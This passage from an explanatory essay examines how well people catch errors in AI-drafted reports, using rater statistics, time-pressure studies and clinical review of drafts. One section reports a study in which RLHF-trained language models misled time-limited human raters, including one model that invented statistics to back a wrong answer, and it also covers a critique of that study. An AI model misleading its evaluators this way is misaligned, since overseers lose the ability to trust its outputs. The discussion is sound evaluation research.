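6. Test them again on new reports before the main task and at regular intervals during it. If the reports are for real use, remove the seeded errors first.

The separate sensitivities in step 4 are important because an overall score can hide poor performance on near-correct values. Here is an invented result for one rater:

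| Seeded error | Planted | Found | Sensitivity | Average confidence in the values missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct, such as 38 for 37 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 95% |
| Clearly different, such as 48 for 37 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 80% |
| Ten times too large, such as 370 for 37 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 60% |
| All | 60 | 42 | 70% | |

This rater would just reach the 70% that Thomson and Reiter required of their crowd workers, but misses over half of the near-correct values. Asking the rater to recheck doubtful values might catch some of the larger errors but few of the near-correct ones, because the rater was almost certain that those were right. It would be better to require the rater to write down the source value each time.

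Small tests let too many weak raters through. A rater whose true sensitivity is 60% has a 25% chance of finding at least 14 of 20 seeded errors and passing a 70% mark. With 60 seeded errors and the same mark, the chance falls to about 7%. Measuring sensitivity for each size of error takes even more seeded errors. The 45% in the table, for example, comes from only 20.

A test with too many errors can also make raters look better than they are. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people noticed more errors in questions when errors were more common. If one value in five is wrong in the test but only one in a hundred in the real reports, the measured sensitivity is probably too high. Spreading the seeded errors over more reports would help but lengthen the test.

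The evidence on feedback and training is mixed, and most of it comes from peer review. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training schemes had little effect and that reviewers' performance sometimes declined over time. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that short courses failed or had only a temporary effect, and suggests calibrating reviewers on test papers. But *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained early-career reviewers with a structured tool were better than journals' usual processes at spotting inadequate reporting in clinical trials, though the tool may explain more of the difference than the training does.

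General training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, could consult a language model about six cases. Physicians whose model gave answers with planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The training didn't remove the problem, though it may have helped somewhat. The trial had no untrained group to test that.

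Regular retests can show whether feedback is working, as long as each test is about as hard as the last. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes one way to do this, in a trial with trainee doctors. The researchers chose five older papers that the trainees were unlikely to have read and planted ten errors in each. The first and last papers were both randomised trials, so the researchers could compare the trainees' reviews of them fairly.

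### Correcting the share of values flagged

Once an evaluator knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity, the formula for prevalence in the first section can correct their results. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose raters with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98 flag 12% of the values in a set of reports:

$$\frac{0.12+0.98-1}{0.60+0.98-1} = \frac{0.10}{0.58} \approx 0.17$$

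So about 17% of the values are wrong, although the raters flagged only 12%. Out of 1,000 values, 172 would be wrong. The raters would flag 60% of those, or about 103, and 2% of the 828 correct values, or about 17. That makes 120 flags, which matches the 12% they flagged.

The result depends heavily on the two rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share of wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 17% |
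| 0.80 | 0.98 | 13% |
| 0.45 | 0.98 | 23% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 4% |

The seeded errors therefore need to resemble the real ones. If a rater finds 80% of the seeded errors because many are ten times too large, but only 45% of the system's real errors because they are close to the correct values, the evaluator will estimate an error rate of 13% instead of 23%.

Specificity is easy to neglect because it is usually close to 1. Suppose the 0.98 comes from four false alarms on 200 correct values. With so few false alarms, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.99, and that uncertainty alone moves the estimate between about 13% and 19%. For systems that make few errors, the formula can even give an estimate below zero. This happens, by a small margin, if raters flag 1.5% of values, because a specificity of 0.98 implies that they would flag about 2% even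 if every value were correct. An evaluator with so few flags should recheck each one against the source instead of relying on the correction.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two raters' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, without any seeded errors. The method is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

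Suppose the first rater finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 errors in common. The second rater found 18 of the first rater's 30, or 60%. If that rater finds 60% of all errors, then the 24 they found are 60% of the total:

$$N = \frac{30\times 24}{18} = 40$$

The two raters found 36 different errors between them, so this leaves four that neither found.

| | Second rater found | Second rater missed | Total |
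|---|---|---|---|
| First rater found | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| First rater missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The calculation assumes that the errors one rater misses are no harder than average for the other. As with the earlier estimate from Thomson and Reiter's data, the result is too low when some errors are hard for everyone. For example, if the reports also contain 20 near-correct values that both raters accept, the estimate is still 40, but there are 60 errors and the raters missed 24. The estimate will also be too low if the raters discuss their findings before they finish, because this increases the overlap.

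Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one rater concentrates on numbers and the other on wording, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. False alarms have the same effect. If three of each rater's unshared errors are actually correct statements, the raters found 27 and 21 real errors, 18 of them shared, and the estimate falls from 40 to about 32. The evaluator should therefore remove false alarms before calculating the estimate.

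Seeded errors can show whether the raters tend to miss the same things. In the example, the first rater misses 25% of errors and the second misses 40%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 10%. Suppose they both miss the same 20% of a set of seeded errors that resemble the real ones. The 36 errors they found are then about 80% of the total, so there are about 45 errors, including nine that neither rater found.

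## Time limits, workload and rare errors

A hospital reviewer who has forty drafts to sign before lunch may miss errors for three reasons. The deadline limits how many values they can look up in each draft. Fatigue may make them less careful with the fortieth draft than with the first. And if nearly everything they check is correct, they may stop expecting errors, even when they are rested and have plenty of time. More time per draft should reduce the time pressure but may not help with the other two problems, so an evaluator needs to measure the three effects separately.

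### What a deadline does to checking

Part of a deadline's effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose a report has 40 values and a reviewer needs 12 seconds to find each one in the source. Looking up all of them takes eight minutes. With less time, the reviewer looks up as many as possible and judges the rest by plausibility. If they accept 95% of the near-correct values they don't look up and 2% of those they do (all these figures are invented), the earlier formula for the miss rate gives:

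| Time per report | Values looked up | Sensitivity to near-correct values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 15 of 40 | 40% |
| 5 minutes | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| 8 minutes | 40 of 40 | 98% |

Three minutes is short, and even eight minutes is well below the 20 to 30 that Thomson and Reiter needed to mark a basketball story. Real reviewers might also react differently, glancing at every value too quickly to compare it properly.

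### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters strict time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, both answers, and a language model's choice with an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

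The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce output that people approve of. A reward model, a second program that imitates human judgements, usually stands in for the people during training. For the programming task, the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because their raters tended to rely on simple tests too. This table gives the raters' miss rates on outputs that were wrong:

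| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave only slightly more correct answers than before. In the first setting, the raters' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

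Raters used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained models were more convincing. One invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and a rater cited them as evidence that the answer was correct. Some wrong programs passed every test that the raters wrote.

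Wen and colleagues had no comparison group without a time limit, so we can't tell from their results how many of these errors the deadline caused. The people who set the correct answers to the reading questions had no time limit, but they never judged the models' arguments. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. Nobody had to check a reported number against a record, and looking up one value takes seconds, whereas rejecting a bad argument may require reading most of the passage. The 65% figure is therefore not a valid miss rate for numbers in a report.

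Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll also dispute the study's training method, after trying to replicate part of the study, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which left too little text to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Training could therefore make the language model's answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. When they trained a newer model with the full passages, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages cut again, it stayed close to chance.

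In a reply included in another version of the critique, *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs.

The critics argue convincingly against treating the study as evidence about ordinary training, but they re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The raters did accept more wrong answers from the models, whatever made those models persuasive. The study is still a useful warning that people with little time can judge badly when a wrong answer comes with a plausible argument.

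### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a deadline in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Their 28 participants, who were pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff, looked at images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an estimate from real software, which was highly accurate on about half of them. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no countdown for the rest.

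An estimate counted as correct for treatment purposes if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test needs. The researchers measured how often a person's estimate was on the right side when they worked alone but moved to the wrong side after they saw wrong advice.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without advice | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
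| Average error with advice | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct decisions overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned decisions | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Advice made the estimates more accurate on average, with or without the countdown. It was less helpful for decisions at the 25% threshold, where it corrected 29 wrong decisions and overturned 38 correct ones.

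Wrong advice overturned a correct decision about 7% of the time, both with and without the countdown, but 280 estimates per condition are too few to rule out a difference of about four percentage points either way. The errors were 8.4 points larger under time pressure, but this gap is even less certain because it is based on 19 cases in each condition and has a margin of error of about 12 points.

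There is better evidence that people followed the advice more closely when they were short of time. If $I$ is a person's own estimate, $A$ the advice and $w$ the weight they give it, their final estimate is

$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A$$

The average weight rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the software suggests 40%, the final estimate is 29.8% without the countdown and 31% with it. Both are above 25% when they should be below it, so time pressure can make an error larger without making such errors more frequent.

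*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment further and again found that the advice had more influence under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. Participants who felt more confident while using the software relied on the advice more, so a reviewer's confidence in a draft they have checked may come partly from the draft itself.

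The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those where the advice was right or the person had already been wrong, so the risk must be higher when someone whose first estimate was right gets wrong advice. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without advice, and some people whose first estimate was close to the 25% threshold would probably have crossed it the second time anyway. Ten seconds per image is also an artificial pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because pathologists usually have many cases to finish rather than a countdown for each one.

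### When faster reading is also better

People who work faster don't always miss more. HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays in two sessions, one with preliminary reports written by software and one without. The drafts cut their average reading time by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* adds that the reports' quality scores also rose.

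The researchers checked accuracy on 258 of the X-rays. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*, sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). Unlike a deadline, the draft gave the radiologists less to write and search for, which saved time, and showed them findings they might have missed.

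These figures measure how many abnormalities the radiologists reported, which is different from how many of the draft's errors they caught. Here is an invented breakdown that gives about the same improvement for pleural abnormalities. Suppose the draft mentions 80% of them. Radiologists then report 95% of the ones it mentions and 55% of the ones it leaves out:

$$0.80\times0.95 + 0.20\times0.55 = 0.87$$

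Overall sensitivity rises from 78% to 87% with the draft. But for abnormalities that the draft leaves out, sensitivity falls from 78% to 55%, assuming these are no harder to see than the others. Similarly, the British breast-screening readers described earlier found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity separately for findings that the draft gets wrong.

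Time savings are smaller in routine work. Huang, Wittbrodt and Teague (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts of X-ray reports in live hospital use. *GenAI boosts radiology reporting efficiency* states that, across 23,960 X-rays, reporting took an average of 159.8 seconds with drafts and 189.2 seconds without. Other doctors reviewed 800 of the cases and found no difference in clinical accuracy, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*. This is reassuring, but a sample of 800 could easily miss a small increase in rare, serious errors.

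*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI in radiology, most of them about software that analyses images rather than writes reports. AI saved time mainly on normal scans, where there is little to find or describe. None of the studies measured whether patients were better off.

### Fatigue over a session

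Reading times can change during the work in ways that an average doesn't show. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes another experiment, in which five radiologists used software to draft reports on 756 chest X-rays. Their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end, and the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned to use the software well or become less strict. Only measuring the errors they missed at each stage could distinguish between these explanations.

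Older experiments on vigilance don't settle the matter either. In them, people watched for brief signals that they could miss by looking away for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A report does too, so reviewers who notice that their attention has drifted can reread the paragraph.

An evaluator can measure fatigue by planting errors of similar difficulty throughout a session and comparing how many of them raters catch at the start and at the end, while keeping the time per report and the error rate constant. Different raters should see the reports in different orders, so that the hardest reports don't always come last. This also keeps comparisons between systems fair, because a tired rater who reads all of one system's reports last will make that system look better than it is.

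### Errors too rare to expect

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises their finding that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

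Other researchers have found the low-prevalence effect with letters, skin lesions and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, so experience evidently doesn't prevent it. The paper also notes that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

People may miss rare targets because answering "absent" again and again gets them into the habit of doing so too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

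People may also demand more evidence before they report something rare, which can be quite sensible. Suppose a value gives a rater a vague doubt, and such doubts are 20 times as common for wrong values as for correct ones. If half of all values are wrong, a value that raises this doubt has a 95% chance of being wrong. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 17%:

$$\frac{0.01\times20}{0.01\times20+0.99\times1}\approx0.17$$

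A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should then accept the value, but a reviewer should still look it up.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, which also led to more false alarms. Since slowing people down didn't help, a longer deadline may not help much with rare errors either. Some results are more hopeful. For example, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect.

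### Does this apply to checking text?

People are probably more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, but most of the evidence comes from studies of images. In a simulated office job where people handled 300 emails, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. People also notice more wrong details in questions, such as Moses named in place of Noah, when such errors are frequent. Neither reading task involved comparing a report with its source.

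*Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found that Danish readers were best at noticing the types of grammar error that are rarest in students' writing, perhaps because common errors had come to look normal. This is compatible with the low-prevalence effect, because the finding concerns how familiar a type of error is from everyday life, while the effect concerns how often errors appear in the task itself. A reviewer could find an unusual error striking and still fail to search for it.

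It is also unclear whether the prevalence of errors should be measured per value or per report. If 1% of values are wrong and each report has 40, about a third of the reports contain an error. Errors will therefore seem much rarer to a reviewer who thinks about values than to one who thinks about reports. Researchers could test which measure matters by changing the length of the reports while keeping the share of wrong values constant.

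Even when the effect is strong, better systems can still let fewer errors through. In the 2005 experiment, people missed targets in 3.5 of every 100 images when targets were common (7% of 50), but in only 0.3 of every 100 when they were rare (30% of 1). They missed fewer targets overall because the miss rate rose only about fourfold, while the number of targets fell by a factor of fifty.

### How many reports leave with an error

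The same reasoning shows what a reviewer's sensitivity means for the finished reports. Suppose a report has $n$ values, each with a probability $p$ of being wrong, and the reviewer finds and corrects a share $s$ of the errors. A given value is still wrong after review with probability $p(1-s)$. If errors and misses are independent, the chance that a report leaves with at least one error is

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-s)\bigr)^n$$

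If a report has 40 values, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a reader catches 60% of wrong values, the chance that at least one error goes unnoticed is $1-0.996^{40}$, or about 15%. If the reader catches 40% of them, the chance is about 21%.

| Reviewer's sensitivity | Wrong values left in 1,000 reports | Reports that leave with an error |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | 33% |
| 40% | 240 | 21% |
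| 60% | 160 | 15% |
| 80% | 80 | 8% |
| 95% | 20 | 2% |

The reviewer would have to catch about 87% of the wrong values to cut the share of reports with an error to 5%. If errors came in clusters, for example because the system copied several values from the wrong patient, the same number of wrong values would be in fewer reports, so the share of reports with an error would be lower.

A more accurate system reduces errors in finished reports, but perhaps by less than its developers expect. If the system's error rate halves to 0.5% and the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, the share of finished reports with an error falls from 15% to about 8%. If the reviewer becomes less alert and catches only 40%, the share falls to 11%. Finished reports would get worse only if the reviewer missed more than 80% of errors.

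A team that can't give every report enough time might check only the riskiest ones. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests this idea on 46,479 machine translations of passages in Pali, an ancient Indian language. An estimated 2.9% had major errors, and the riskiest 40% of the translations contained 63.2% of these. By my calculation, about 4.6% of the translations selected for review would have major errors, so reviewers would also see errors more often. Language models rather than people labelled the errors, so these figures are provisional.

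Whether it is worth checking only the riskiest reports depends on how much time reviewers have. The reviewer from the first table catches 40% of near-correct values in three minutes per report. If reports followed the same pattern, checking only the riskiest 40% would give this reviewer seven and a half minutes for each, enough to look up 37 of the 40 values and catch 91% of the errors in those reports. That is about 58% of all errors, compared with 40% when checking every report. With eight minutes available for every report, the reviewer would catch 98% of errors by checking them all, and checking only the riskiest would leave 37% of errors in reports that nobody reviewed.

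## Clinicians reviewing machine-written drafts

How easily a clinician can find an error in a machine-written draft depends partly on what they can compare it with. A radiologist has the image, but a doctor reviewing a note about the morning's consultation may have only their memory.

| Draft | What the software works from | What the reviewer can check | What is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
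| Reply to a patient's message | The message, often with parts of the chart | The message, the chart and current medical guidance | Outdated advice, a question nobody asked, an urgent symptom treated as routine |
| Visit note | A recording of the consultation | Memory, plus the recording or transcript if the system keeps them | Things the patient said that are missing from the note |
| Radiology report | The image, or findings that a radiologist has already written down | The image and earlier scans | Missing findings, wrong comparisons with an earlier scan |

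### Eighteen patient messages and four wrong drafts

Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well doctors check the drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed drafts of replies to 18 messages in a simulated inbox, and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

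| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Knowing the drug, or checking the medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current guidance |
| Signs of a possible blood clot not treated as urgent | The patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | The message about the child |

None of these errors seems to have been a wrong number, although outdated vaccination advice could include a wrong date or interval. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about values that are almost right. The misspelled drug name is the most similar case, since it probably differed from the correct name by a letter or two.

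PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed the error in each of four drafts. On average, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Because this average is so close to the 65% minimum, the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch. Only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics adds that 35% to 45% of participants sent the erroneous drafts without edits. That is seven to nine people per draft, so at least four others edited each draft but left the error in.

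The child's case shows how a harmless-looking reply can be dangerous. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood, and it can kill within days. The message described textbook signs, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five physicians flagged the problem. All of that advice may have been correct for a stomach virus, so a physician had to think of a different diagnosis after reading a plausible one.

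With only 20 physicians, the miss rates are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how much automation bias contributed to the misses. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less alert because most drafts were fine. This may be part of the explanation, but errors weren't rare, since four of the 18 drafts contained them. If real drafts contain fewer errors, physicians may check them even less carefully. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

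### How much clinicians would edit

Research at Dartmouth College seems to point the other way, because it suggests that clinicians would rewrite most of a typical draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts by six language models with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Another language model acted as the judge. It looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft and counted the matches ($M$), the content the clinician would have to add ($A$) and the content they would have to delete ($D$). The score combines the three:

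$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained what kinds of content clinicians include, scored 0.26. About 20% of its content matched the clinician's reply, and it covered 43% of what the clinician wrote.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 26% reduction in editing, but the comparison is with deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. Suppose a clinician wants to make 10 points and the draft contains 20, of which four match. The clinician deletes 16 points and adds six, which is 22 changes instead of 30, or 27% fewer. Starting with an empty page would have taken only 10 additions. The draft could still save time, since deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, but the score doesn't measure time. No clinician edited a draft in this study, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When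 Writing to Patients* lists the time doctors spend on editing as a subject for future work.

Many of the estimated edits are probably matters of preference. The researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages. When they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below Gemini's score. If one competent clinician would rewrite most of another's reply, heavy editing doesn't mean a draft is wrong.

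But some of the differences matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas 2% of drafts from models with a basic prompt included such questions. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of those drafts and 34% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that her diet might need adjusting, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

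The Dartmouth result is compatible with Biro's. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much a draft differs from what a clinician would have written alone, but a clinician who sees the draft first may leave much of that difference unedited. For example, a clinician who would have asked about pregnancy might instead read the draft's advice about diet, find it reasonable and send it.

In real use, clinicians seem to reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to every message that needed none, and 80% of messages received no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, where nearly all drafts needed editing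 before clinicians could send them. The physicians in Biro's study had to deal with every draft, so their miss rates may not apply to the drafts that busy clinicians choose to use. Clinicians who ignore a draft also avoid its errors, but they get no benefit from the software.

The amount of editing a draft needs is a poor guide to how dangerous its errors are. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) asked seven oncologists to mark errors in 50 machine-written documents that explained cancer specialists' recommendations to patients. The oncologists marked errors in 16% of the paragraphs and typically rated the effort of correcting a document as low. Yet 15 of the 50 documents contained at least one critical error, which could harm the patient. Five of these were among the 25 documents that the model wrote from instructions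 alone, and ten were among the 25 for which it also received an expert's example, though that difference could be due to chance. Correcting a tenfold dose error can take one keystroke, so a reviewer who judges a draft by how much needs changing could underestimate the risk.

### Visit notes and the missing recording

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and writes a note about it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the steps. A microphone captures the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then reviews and approves the note. Some products automatically delete the recording and transcript, which protects the patient's privacy but also removes the source of the note.

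Both the transcript and the note can introduce errors. In a test with orthodontic records, one program changed the instructed time for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that error, but might not notice a change to 14 hours. Software also often drops or misinterprets short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If a patient says "uh-uh" when the doctor asks about chest pain, the note may report chest pain in a sentence that reads normally.

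A language model leaves out some content when it shortens a transcript into a note. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented content, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts had relevant content that the notes omitted. Of the invented sentences, 44% could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

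Invented content may look like the bigger danger, but a conversation has many more sentences than a note. Suppose a consultation has 200 sentences and the note has 40 (these lengths are made up):

| | Expected errors | Expected errors that could change care |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Invented sentences | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In this example, omissions cause about four times as many serious errors and are harder to find. A reviewer can check whether the patient said each thing in the note, but nothing in the note reminds them that the patient also mentioned a fall last week.

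In direct comparisons, clinicians writing notes from scratch left out more than the software did, so the software may not have made omissions more common. But clinicians reviewing a draft have to notice what it left out, and reading a fluent summary takes much less recall of the consultation than writing one. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, which isn't enough time to listen to a 15-minute consultation again, even if the recording still exists.

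### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues cite a very encouraging result from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are easy to misread as shares of errors. The notes date from 2016, when doctors dictated them and software only transcribed the speech. A professional transcriptionist edited each note before the physician read and signed it.

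| | Software's version | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors in numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the rest by about half. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the errors that reached them were the ones a professional had already missed. The physicians also had only the text and their memory of dictating it, whereas the transcriptionists had the recording. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature.

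Physicians removed only 29% of all the errors that reached them, though they were better at catching significant ones. Errors in numbers fell only from 12 to 10 after their review. Twelve errors are too few to estimate how often physicians miss wrong numbers, and some may have been harmless. Still, the result isn't reassuring, and it is one of the few direct observations of doctors reviewing wrong numbers in real notes.

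One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours "as needed", but the signed note was still missing "as needed" after both reviews. Another signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass". Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks that transcriptionists insert when they can't make out a word, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. These marks are easy to see, so some physicians probably signed without reading the whole note.

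The counts in the table may be too low. Two people searched the notes for errors, and in a sample of 33 notes each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

The 7.8% is probably too optimistic for an ambient scribe. A transcriptionist doesn't usually check the scribe's drafts, and a language model rarely makes an error as conspicuous as "driving an Academy", which the speech-recognition software wrote for a patient who was driving a Camry.

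### How much clinicians say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 respondents included in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, and the most common tasks were referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries. These regular users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record.

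Clinicians may still have read the other 30% before it went into the record. A clinician may check a discharge summary line by line but only skim a letter that confirms an appointment. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such selective checking from complacency. Selective checking could work well if clinicians know which documents are likely to contain errors. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors in the documents they check. If errors are spread evenly and clinicians check 70% of the documents, they catch 42% of all errors. If the documents they choose contain 90% of the errors, they catch 54%. Errors in the unchecked documents still go through, and the survey did not measure how many errors clinicians caught.

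Nearly two-thirds of the regular users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. These people said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had never found one. Finding an error may make people more careful, or people who check more may find more errors. Users who trusted the software more tended to check less, although the correlation was fairly weak (−0.31), and again either could be causing the other.

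Only 46% of the staff invited returned a questionnaire, and people may overstate how carefully they work. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence that clinicians know their checking is incomplete than of how much they check. It also describes the effort they put into checking rather than their success at finding errors. Several physicians in Biro's study read the drafts closely enough to edit them but still missed the errors.

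### Radiology drafts with planted errors

A radiologist always has the image and can find any visible error in the draft by checking carefully. But the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists often follow a wrong suggestion even with the image in front of them.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft chest CT reports from the findings in existing reports and to add one to three errors to half of the drafts, such as a false finding or a missing one. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 scans. They edited one of these drafts for about half of the reports, and a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest. An independent radiologist then checked the 59 usable reports for clinically significant errors.

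The final reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, and the drafts saved time. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can speed up reporting while maintaining accuracy. The evidence on accuracy is weak because the averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with the template. By my rough calculation, the true error rate with drafts could be anywhere from 70% lower to 75% higher than with the template. The researchers also don't report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected, so the study provides no estimate of the readers' sensitivity to errors.

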